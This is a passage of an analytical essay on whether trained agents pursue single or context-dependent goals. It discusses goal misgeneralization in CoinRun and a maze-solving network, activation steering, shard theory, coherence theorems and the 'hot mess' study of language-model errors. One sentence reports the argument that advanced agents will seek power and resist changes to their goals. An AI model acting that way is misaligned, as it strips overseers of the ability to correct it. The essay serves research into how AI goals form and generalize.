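They estimated w from moment to moment, counting values above 0.85 or below 0.15 as chasing one prey and values in between as a blend. Players spent between 36% and 43% of the time blending, depending on the group and on how much the prey were worth. In a comparison of models for 13 participants, the blending model had an average probability of 84%, ahead of models in which players chased only one prey at a time or steered by a combination of the two prey's positions.

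This is decent evidence against a simple switch between goals. But the models partly contain one another, so, as Chericoni and colleagues say, the 84% is only a comparison among these three and does not show that any of them is right. The estimates of w are also rough. On simulated trials, where the true value was known, the estimated and true courses of w had an average correlation of 0.57. Some of the apparent blending could therefore be an abrupt switch that the method made look gradual.

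Recordings from the patients' brains give some independent support. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that earlier work had linked to changes of strategy, the activity of groups of neurons closely followed w as players switched prey. Chericoni and colleagues could tell from this activity which way a player was switching 61% of the time before the switch and 62.5% of the time after it, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is weak, but it suggests that w corresponds to something in the brain.

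A player who blends two pursuits does not necessarily have two goals. Every player was collecting points, and a player who has not yet seen which prey will be easier to catch may do well to steer between them. The study starts from a result in control theory that a blend of simple controllers can approximate the best way to pursue several targets, with weights that depend on how valuable each target is. On that reading, the two pursuits are means to one end. The study is evidence against the common assumption that somebody who serves two goals must be serving only one of them at any given moment. Fitting a switching model to a player who blends would produce a sequence of intentions that the player never had.

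### When nobody knows what decides

Researchers know a trained agent's reward function, but this has not made the agent's choice between goals easy to explain. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where they could explicitly specify only some of the goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and Dorn and colleagues found the choice between them "often inexplicable".

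They propose that the mixture is really a set of context-conditional goals. Designers can tell an agent which goal to pursue through an extra input, a technique called goal conditioning. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment can act as such an input even if no one intended it, and they tried to find out which features lead to which goal. The choice of goal often remained inexplicable, so the features they considered can have accounted for only part of it.

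The rest may not have been random, because a network may respond to a feature no person would think to list, such as the colour of a few pixels near the edge of the picture. Replaying the same level many times would help test this, since a choice that depends only on the level should come out the same way each time. Finding the responsible feature is harder. Researchers can use a regression to relate the agent's choices to measured features of each level, as others did with the maze-solving network. But if they try 50 features that have nothing to do with the choice, two or three will probably pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck. A feature explains the choice only if it keeps predicting it in new levels, which is the same standard that a single goal with a switch in it has to meet.

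An agent's training history may suggest where to look for its goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared agents trained on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks, testing them in more than 250 environments outside their training. Salient features drove how the agents generalized, and goals learned early in training could persist and influence later ones. So if an agent learned to fetch gems before coins, a gem in a test level might still change what it does. A researcher who knew only about the coins would have no reason to record where the gems were.

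## Heuristics and shards in a maze-solving network

An agent that once earned reward from gems may turn aside for one because it wants the gem or out of habit. Psychologists consider the same two explanations for animal behaviour. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects to get it, or because it has learned a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the food no longer plays any part. Such a link is a heuristic, meaning that it leads from a situation to an action regardless of what the outcome is worth.

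### Devaluing the outcome

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test to distinguish the two explanations. An animal learns to press a lever for a particular food. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make that food worthless to the animal, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. They return the animal to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food. An animal that was pressing to get the food should now press less. If it presses as much as before, the pressing was a habit. The experimenters withhold the food because receiving something it now dislikes after each press could make the animal stop even if the pressing was a habit.

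In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. They drank about the same amount before both tests, so a difference in fullness doesn't explain the result.

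Rats in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) learned to press a different lever for each of two signals. The experimenters then gave some of the rats sugar pellets together with a drug that made them ill, and these rats then ate far fewer pellets. When the levers delivered no pellets, they still pressed as much as the other rats and chose the correct lever for each signal. They pressed less only once the levers delivered pellets again. So an animal can respond correctly to different situations even when the value of the outcome doesn't influence what it does. The same could be true of an agent that runs skilfully through unfamiliar CoinRun levels.

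Habits and goals can also coexist. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats kept pressing a lever for a food that had made them ill, but in the same test they went to the food tray less often. Whether the rats were acting on a goal therefore depends on which of the two behaviors is considered.

This test is hard to run on a network with fixed weights and no memory. The obvious way to make a coin worth less to such a network is further training, but that would weaken a habit as readily as a desire, just as pellets at the lever did for the rats. Researchers therefore have to look for other signs that a network is steering towards something.

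### What shard theory claims

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, in which much of what people call values lies somewhere between a habit and a goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, and extends them to similar occasions. This creates an influence towards friendship that is active only in some situations. On this theory, a person's values are made of many such influences.

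In a maze, "turn right at every fork" would be a heuristic. A shard might steer the agent towards cheese from any position, but only when the cheese was close. A unified goal of getting cheese would explain the agent's choices in every maze, however far away the cheese was.

LawrenceC, who summarised shard theory in 2022 but was not on the team behind it, describes shards as making bids to a planner. A shard influences the planner in whatever ways have led to reward before, and by default does no planning of its own. For example, if remembering the taste of juice has often led a baby's planner to produce plans that end in juice, the baby's juice shard will tend to bring up that memory.

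The theory also makes the testable prediction that a trained network will end up with several goals, each most active in situations like those in which pursuing it earned reward. If so, someone who knew the training history could predict which goal the network would pursue in a given situation.

### Cheese or corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, had also trained fifteen networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. The cheese always lay in the top-right square of the maze for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network trained with the 5 × 5 area. This network has about 3.5 million parameters and no memory.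 At every step it receives a small picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put.

In the test, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The mouse started at the bottom left and sometimes went to the cheese, but sometimes headed for the top right instead.

This is not quite the CoinRun experiment with a mouse in it. In CoinRun, an agent that simply ran to the end of the level got every coin in training. A mouse that went to the top-right corner and stopped would have missed most of the cheese in training, because the cheese could be on any free square of the 5 × 5 area, and yet the trained network found it nearly every time. So "reach the corner" was never a candidate goal in the strict sense of explaining the training behaviour equally well. Turner made much of this in a comment on Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues' first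 report of the project (March 2023), a blog post with the same title as the paper. He argued that people often imagine training as picking out the goals that earn the most reward and then settling on one of them, whereas this network had learned a pull towards the corner that would not have earned full reward by itself. (Another reader doubted that anyone held the view he was attacking.)

Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether features of the maze would predict the choice. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, a fork where the way to the cheese and the way to the corner part. They also dropped mazes with cheese in the training area, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a person who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time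 in mazes that it had not been fitted to. The distances were

- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese,
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, ignoring walls, and
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner.

The longer any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network "pursues multiple context-dependent goals". They reason that if the maze predicts the network's choice, the network is not choosing at random. That inference is right, and it counts against the idea that the network simply picks among several goals at random. But a network with one fixed goal that weighs the cheese against the corner would also choose predictably.

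The regression also recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese, but in some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues admitted in the first report that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had at first dismissed these runs as exceptions. They came to think that the agent's goals were richer than any combination of the two.

### Would a single discounting goal do the same?

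The most obvious single-goal explanation is that the network discounts distant rewards, as the reward-maximizing agents of textbooks do. Suppose it values the cheese at A and the corner at B, can have only one of them, and multiplies the value by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step on the way. If the cheese is c steps away and the corner k steps, it goes for the cheese when

A × γᶜ > B × γᵏ, or equivalently c − k < ln(A ÷ B) ÷ ln(1 ÷ γ)

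With A = 10, B = 8 and γ = 0.99, the mouse takes the cheese whenever it is at most 22 steps farther than the corner. With the same values, it therefore fetches the cheese in some mazes and ignores it in others.

This rule depends only on walking distances. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one route from the fork to the cheese. Two mazes might both have a 20-step route, which winds back to cheese just behind the wall in one and leads straight across the maze in the other. If the corner is equally far in both, a discounting agent makes the same choice in both. A network that is more likely to fetch the cheese behind the wall is responding to how close the cheese looks in the picture, which doesn't help it collect discounted reward.

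Turner predicted such an effect from shard theory before the project began. In training, the mouse earned its reward by moving towards nearby cheese close to the corner, so the pull of the cheese should be strongest in similar mazes. The first analysis found the effect, and the first report featured it prominently. A prediction made in advance is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, but this prediction did not hold up well.

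Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner's *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (April 2023) reports the follow-up statistics. Cheese that is close to the fork in a straight line is usually also close along the maze's paths. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression. So Grietzer and Turner left out one distance at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

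| Distances in the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| None (always predicting "cheese") | 71.4% |

Leaving out the straight-line distance from fork to cheese lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly a thousand. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy. Grietzer and Turner say they only weakly believe the effect is real, and Turner regretted making it a headline result.

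The paper came out six months later. Its main text still says that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, but the appendix states this more cautiously. The appendix repeats the regression for thirteen of the fifteen networks, with only about 550 mazes each. The other two never pursued cheese outside the top-right area. The effect of straight-line distance is exactly zero in three of the thirteen, slightly reversed in one and very small in two more, but all thirteen were less likely to pursue the cheese when it was more steps away. I would not rely much on the straight-line effect.

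The distance between the cheese and the corner is much better evidence. Leaving it out led to a drop of 6.5 points, and cheese further from the corner attracted the mouse less in all thirteen networks. In one maze from the first report, the mouse makes a detour of four squares for cheese on its way to the top right. In another, it walks past cheese that is only two squares off its route but further from the corner. The discounting rule has no term for the distance between the cheese and the corner. Cheese further from the corner usually means a longer walk to the corner, which should make a discounting agent keener on the cheese.

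Discounting may still partly explain the mouse's choices. The first analysis had a fourth feature, the distance from the fork to the corner, and the mouse was more likely to take the cheese when this distance was long. Turner and colleagues found that confusing, but a reader pointed out that it makes sense if a long walk discourages the mouse from going to the corner, as it does with the cheese. Grietzer and Turner later set the feature aside as a statistical artefact because its effect changed direction depending on which other distances were in the regression. A real discounting effect could also change direction in this way. When the fork is far from the corner, the cheese tends to be far from the corner too, which makes the mouse less likely to take it. The opposite effect, from discounting, would therefore appear only once the regression controlled for the cheese's position.

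A slightly more complex single goal might also explain why the network is drawn to cheese near the corner. In one version that Grietzer and Turner suggest, the agent gains more value at each step the closer it is to the corner, gets a fixed bonus for cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that taking the cheese ends the run. Such an agent would pick up cheese near the corner because it expects to keep gaining value there afterward. They doubt that this model would predict the network's choices in detail, but they say that models of this kind should be tested fairly.

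So the statistics are evidence against fixed values with simple discounting, but they don't rule out every account in which the network pursues a single goal. Grietzer and Turner prefer to describe the network as a set of simple parts whose influence depends on the context, partly because a utility function that produced the same behavior would have to combine distances in a strange way. They also weakly suspect that the network's priorities change as the mouse moves through a maze. Choices at the fork can't settle whether they do, because an agent with shifting priorities and an agent with one complicated utility function could make the same choices there. Researchers would have to compare the network's choices at many squares of the same maze.

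A small project from 2024 examined the same network's behavior at many squares of a maze without inner walls. With no cheese present, the mouse clearly headed for the top-right corner only when it was near the other edges and corners. In the middle, it showed no particular direction. Cheese changed the mouse's moves sharply when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. Yet even when the mouse was far from the cheese, simple classifiers could detect from most of the network's layers whether the maze contained any.

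This is some evidence against the discounting explanation, because a discounting agent still values distant cheese, and in the middle of an empty maze nothing pulled the mouse strongly in any other direction. The result doesn't show whether straight-line distance or the number of steps matters, though, since the two are nearly the same without walls. It also rests mostly on inspecting pictures of the mouse's preferred moves, and the network had never trained in a maze without walls.

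### Moving the target inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for activations inside the network that depend on the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. In channel 55, positive values appear where the cheese is and move when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels and picked out eleven that seemed to track the cheese.

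To check this, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but also carry something else.

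The contrast was weaker when measured over all the squares of 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the second maze was chosen regardless of where its cheese lay, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. Mini and colleagues say this is somewhat weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely accurate. They add that an average doesn't show whether a swap makes many tiny changes or a few large ones in important places, such as the fork.

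The researchers then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner. Asked about targets elsewhere, Turner guessed that editing all eleven channels would succeed about half the time for the top left and about 14% of the time for the bottom right, but he had not measured this.

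Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to a target, so that long and short routes would be comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures are per step, so if every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

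The effects of such edits are hard to explain if the network has learned only fixed links from pictures to key presses. Changing one number inside the network can send the mouse along a whole route to a place where there is nothing to see. But the edits don't show that the network has several goals. One reader of the first report asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. An agent with a single, constant desire for cheese would also go to the wrong place if somebody changed that belief.

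Turner replied that he counts a change in where the agent "thinks" the cheese is as a change to its cheese-seeking, and that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not motivations. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the reader's point. The team also gave a more substantial answer, which is that several channels record the cheese's position and seem to encourage pursuing it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

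Another experiment comes closer to separating the influence of the cheese from that of the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, took the difference, and subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. They also made a "top-right vector" from a maze altered so that an open path reached further into the corner, and adding it drew the mouse to the corner. Each change kept its effect when they made both at once, so the two influences are at least partly separate.

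However, neither intervention is like making a rat's food worthless. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position, so the vector seems to hide cheese at a particular spot. A devaluation test would have to leave the network able to see the cheese and change only how much it values the cheese. By the standard psychologists apply to rats, the mouse's pursuit of cheese could still be an elaborate habit.

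### One small network and a loose definition

Some readers thought the network too weak to support conclusions about more capable agents. One predicted that DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its surroundings, would find the cheese much more often in the test, and offered an even bet that it would do so more than 90% of the time. Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It found the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. Networks that the team trained itself behaved similarly. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a figure above 90%, but the discussion did not lead to an experiment.

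The reader also blamed the training, and predicted that putting the cheese in more varied places would produce an agent that always fetched it. Turner expected many small changes to the training to make little difference, and noted that even the network with the 15 × 15 area sometimes went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. But he thought scattering the training cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze might well produce an agent that came closer to pursuing cheese everywhere.

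Turner made a further concession that seems to me more damaging than either objection.

He thinks a deep convolutional network like this one could hardly learn to search explicitly for the best route, because its layers are badly suited to search. If so, the network could hardly have contained the kind of optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues describe, whether or not training favours one. Finding a set of separate influences in a network that could hold little else is weak evidence about agents that can plan.

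The theory also has no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a given network. Critics have complained that it does not rule out describing shards as subagents, each with its own utility function, that become active in certain contexts. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and gave this as his reason for starting the maze project. Mini and colleagues describe their findings only in terms of goals and circuits, without using the word "shard".

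LawrenceC tried to distinguish shards from subagents by arguing that a shard may be inactive most of the time and need not be rational. A commenter who had developed a subagent theory of the human mind replied that his subagents could also be inactive most of the time, and that some were "habitual" and mostly carried out strategies that had worked before. LawrenceC conceded that the two theories had a lot in common, but found it odd to call something an agent if it only has habits.

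If shards do no planning of their own, researchers could test for the difference between a shard and a subagent that has a utility function and can plan. Suppose an agent has always reached its cheese by one kind of route, and a tester blocks that route and opens an unfamiliar one. The subagent would take the new route, but a shard that only repeats what has worked would fail unless the agent has a planner for the shard to influence. The maze network's mazes don't allow this test, because each has a single route to the cheese.

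More recent experiments bear on the theory's claim about training history, though not on what shards are. Brown and Young found in 2026 that goals learned early in training can persist and influence later ones, as we would expect if shard theory were true. But we would expect the same result if the agents had several ordinary goals, or habits that later training never quite removed.

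## Whether more capable agents have more unified goals

Some readers thought the maze network was too weak to provide much evidence about capable agents. If they were right, its separate pulls towards the cheese and the corner may reflect limited ability, and a more capable agent might have one goal that explains all its choices. Asking which goal an agent pursues would then make more sense as agents improved. The two main arguments for expecting this are that agents with conflicting preferences lose things they value, and that an agent trained in many different settings needs one fixed goal to guide it.

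### Agents that trade in circles

Suppose an agent prefers a coin to a gem, a gem to a key, and a key to a coin. If it has a coin, it will pay a small fee to swap the coin for a key, another to swap the key for a gem, and a third to swap the gem for the coin it started with. It has then paid three fees for nothing, and it would make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Language models may already be vulnerable to it, since at least one philosopher reports that they make circular choices of this kind when asked to choose between actions.

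The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the usual argument from such cases in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) before attacking it. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Going round the circle, for example, is dominated by keeping the coin. The argument then has three steps:

1. Mathematical theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
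2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who make this argument typically add that such agents will seem goal-directed, seek power and resist attempts to change their goals.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because any policy maximizes some utility function. Even an agent that wants the coin on desert levels and the end of the level everywhere else maximizes one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has disputed the step from coherence to goal-directed behaviour, while *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends it. A stronger conclusion requires limiting what the agent can care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this by considering only values over the state of the world at one final time. This rules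 out explaining the circular trades by supposing that the agent enjoys trading.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley himself objects to the first step. In the best-known of the theorems, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which the agent prefers. Continuity means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

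The theorem is not about dominated strategies. Thornley finds that none of the other theorems people cite supports the first step either. Dutch book arguments concern exploitation, but they only constrain an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments might show that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives one for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Thornley therefore concentrates on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

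An agent with incomplete preferences neither prefers one of certain options to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

This person can lose a dollar. They start with the egg and the dollar and swap both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have. Then they swap the album for the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album either. Thornley points out that their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. They could follow the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, which they turned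 down earlier.

Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. No money pump for completeness can exploit such an agent, yet no utility function represents its preferences. Thornley claims only that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced agents to have complete preferences, not that their preferences will have gaps. Some readers thought he needed a stronger case against completeness. The policy also requires a memory of what the agent has turned down, which the maze network lacked.

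In a decorrelation test, a gap can look like indifference. If an agent sometimes goes for the coin and sometimes for the end of the level, testers could put a second coin beside the first. An agent that was indifferent before should now always go for the coins, while one with a gap might still go either way. EJT (Thornley's username) suggests in a comment that caring about a plan only if it has passed a check may involve incomplete preferences. If conditional goals like this one do, an agent whose goals depend on context might avoid exploitation without ever merging those goals.

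### Would an agent repair its own inconsistencies?

An agent that can modify itself might notice that its preferences conflict and fix them. One answer to the blogger nostalgebraist's question *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things. If human Alice turns a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Human Alice may therefore chain up the werewolf or look for a cure, or the two may agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Both approaches would replace Alice's unstable goals with a stable one.

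This works because both Alices care about the same switch. The agent that wants coins on desert levels and wants to reach the end of other levels has no such conflict. Nothing it does on one level affects another, so it would gain nothing by restricting what it does on desert levels. Conflict becomes more likely when an agent's tasks share money, time or equipment, as they would for an assistant that runs somebody's whole business.

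Even an agent that tries to become more consistent may fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas but is indifferent between bananas and pears. Grace suspects that such useless repairs are rarer than helpful ones but doesn't claim to know. She accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence and argues that only evidence can show how fast it would change a given system.

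### One fixed goal for many settings

A question about the structure people tend to assume in advanced AI prompted the story of Alice. As nostalgebraist describes it, such a system has many abilities that serve subgoals, such as working out what people are thinking or finding simple explanations for what it observes. A "wrapper" around these abilities holds the system's final goal. The goal directs the abilities, but nothing they discover can change it. An agent with this structure would want to protect its goal, but that doesn't explain how the structure would arise.

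People's goals seem to change as they learn more. In a follow-up essay, nostalgebraist imagines a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and the theory of a kind of disordered magnet at thirty, with each interest growing out of the last. A "wrapper-mind", whose goal stays fixed, would instead use the thirty-year-old's abilities to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

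The best argument that training would produce a wrapper-mind comes from a later online debate. An agent trained on thousands of different games until it can win unfamiliar ones needs a general ability to work out strategies, because a rule such as "shoot the players in red" fails in a game about farming. The agent also needs a goal to direct this ability, and goals tied to particular games don't apply in new ones. Training strengthens the ability only when using it earns reward, so designing better doughnuts in the middle of a race would strengthen neither the ability nor the habit of using it for doughnuts. The more powerful the ability becomes, the closer the goal has to be to winning, because pursuing a poor substitute very effectively would stop earning reward. So a capable agent should end up with one fixed goal close to winning, and flexible means of pursuing it.

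The other side replied that the agent pursues something different in every game and may never represent winning in general. Suppose it enters an unfamiliar game, sees that everyone has a gun and wears red or blue, and recalls that shooting the other team has worked in similar games. It can adopt shooting the other team as its goal for now and use its general abilities to pursue it. An agent with the fixed goal of winning would be no better off in a very strange game, such as one that players win by standing still for 30 seconds, because it too would have to try things and see what the game rewarded.

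Its defender asked what practical difference there was between a fixed goal of winning and a mechanism that reliably produced the right goal in every game. The reply gave the example of animals, which eat, rest, flee and look after their young, all of which tends to spread their genes. An animal that cared about spreading its genes as such should behave very differently once it learned that it could clone itself, while one that cared only about food, rest, safety and its young would carry on as before. A tester could apply the same idea to an agent by offering a new way to win that has nothing in common with the old ones, telling the agent about it, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

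An agent can be competent across many settings without a unified goal, though some kinds of competence may require one. Grace imagines a robot made entirely of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It would have no tendency to become more coherent, but she also wouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of tidying. Its usefulness would depend on how often the house changed.

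Another answer to nostalgebraist's question describes values as a spread of possible goals, with the situation strongly affecting which ones are active. On this view, which is close to shard theory, a system can be very capable without a single final goal. But the same answer accepts that if the system's parts were intelligent enough, they should agree on a joint policy that left no part worse off than necessary, and the system would then act as though it had a utility function. The disagreement over whether goals unify is therefore partly about how capable an agent has to be before it acts this way, which is a question for experiments.

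### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, according to which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of which he is an author, tested a version of it on language models. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its errors into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. Their measure is

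error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, a model's error-incoherence is the sum of the variances in its answers divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If each answer is recorded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and error is measured by squared differences, the average error is 2(1 − p), of which 2p(1 − p) is variance. The error-incoherence is therefore p, which is 0.9 for a model that is right nine times out of ten and 0.1 for one that is right once in ten. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different measure of distance, but found the same general pattern with squared differences.

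They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems that required editing code, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would want to survive. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question.

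The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues was that, for all the tasks and models, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. However, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced it, because variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

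The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

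They also included a 2023 survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about how people use the two words, but it provides little evidence about how AI systems fail.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will fail inconsistently, in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to prevent designers from rewarding the wrong thing.

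### Criticism and replies

RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accepts that error-incoherence rises with task length but thinks the paper overstates its results on model size. He writes that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. He also doubts that the results from the small networks are evidence about misaligned goals, since the smallest networks missed the target for lack of ability.

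He objects mainly to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would have an error-incoherence above 99.9%, although it almost never fails. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Readers who take "incoherent" in its ordinary sense will misjudge both models.

A second critic questioned the result for reasoning length. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could justify any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered. Splitting the answers to each question into halves controls for difficulty but not for this effect. The correlation would still help predict when answers will vary, but it would be weaker evidence of what long reasoning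 does to a model.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein revised the accompanying blog post and apologised for its haste, but he defended the paper. He considered two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the small networks, robust evidence that error-incoherence rises with intelligence, and only the third, the language models, mixed. In his view, more intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on a fixed task more coherent, while longer tasks clearly make them less coherent. Since smarter models will do longer tasks, he expects their errors to be less coherent overall.

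He also thought a model with tiny bias and larger variance would be much better than one with consistent errors. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would differ between copies and change over time within each copy. But the simple case above suggests an exception. An agent that fetches the coin in 999 runs out of 1,000 and heads straight for the end of the level in the other has an error-incoherence of 0.999, even though its rare failures all serve the same goal.

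In the discussion under RobertM's post, one reader separated two ideas that both sides had been calling coherence. The first is the ability to combine many actions over a long time to achieve something, which AI companies are working hard to increase. The second is how well everything a system does serves one purpose, compared with how well it could. Google may be less coherent in the second sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. If this is right, an agent could get better at long projects while those projects became less related to one another.

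### Consistent errors and unified goals

Error-incoherence doesn't measure coherence in the second sense either, because it compares a model's answers to the same question and doesn't test whether its answers to different questions serve the same goal. For example, suppose four agents each play 100 levels many times. The intended goal is to fetch the coin, and 60 of the levels have a desert background. With squared differences and two possible outcomes (coin or no coin), the scores are as follows.

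| Agent | Coins fetched | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants the end of the level | 0% | 0 |
| Wants the coin on desert levels and the end on others | 60% | 0 |
| Wants the coin or the end, chosen at random in each run | 60% | 0.6 |
| Always wants the coin but gets lost in 40% of runs | 60% | 0.6 |

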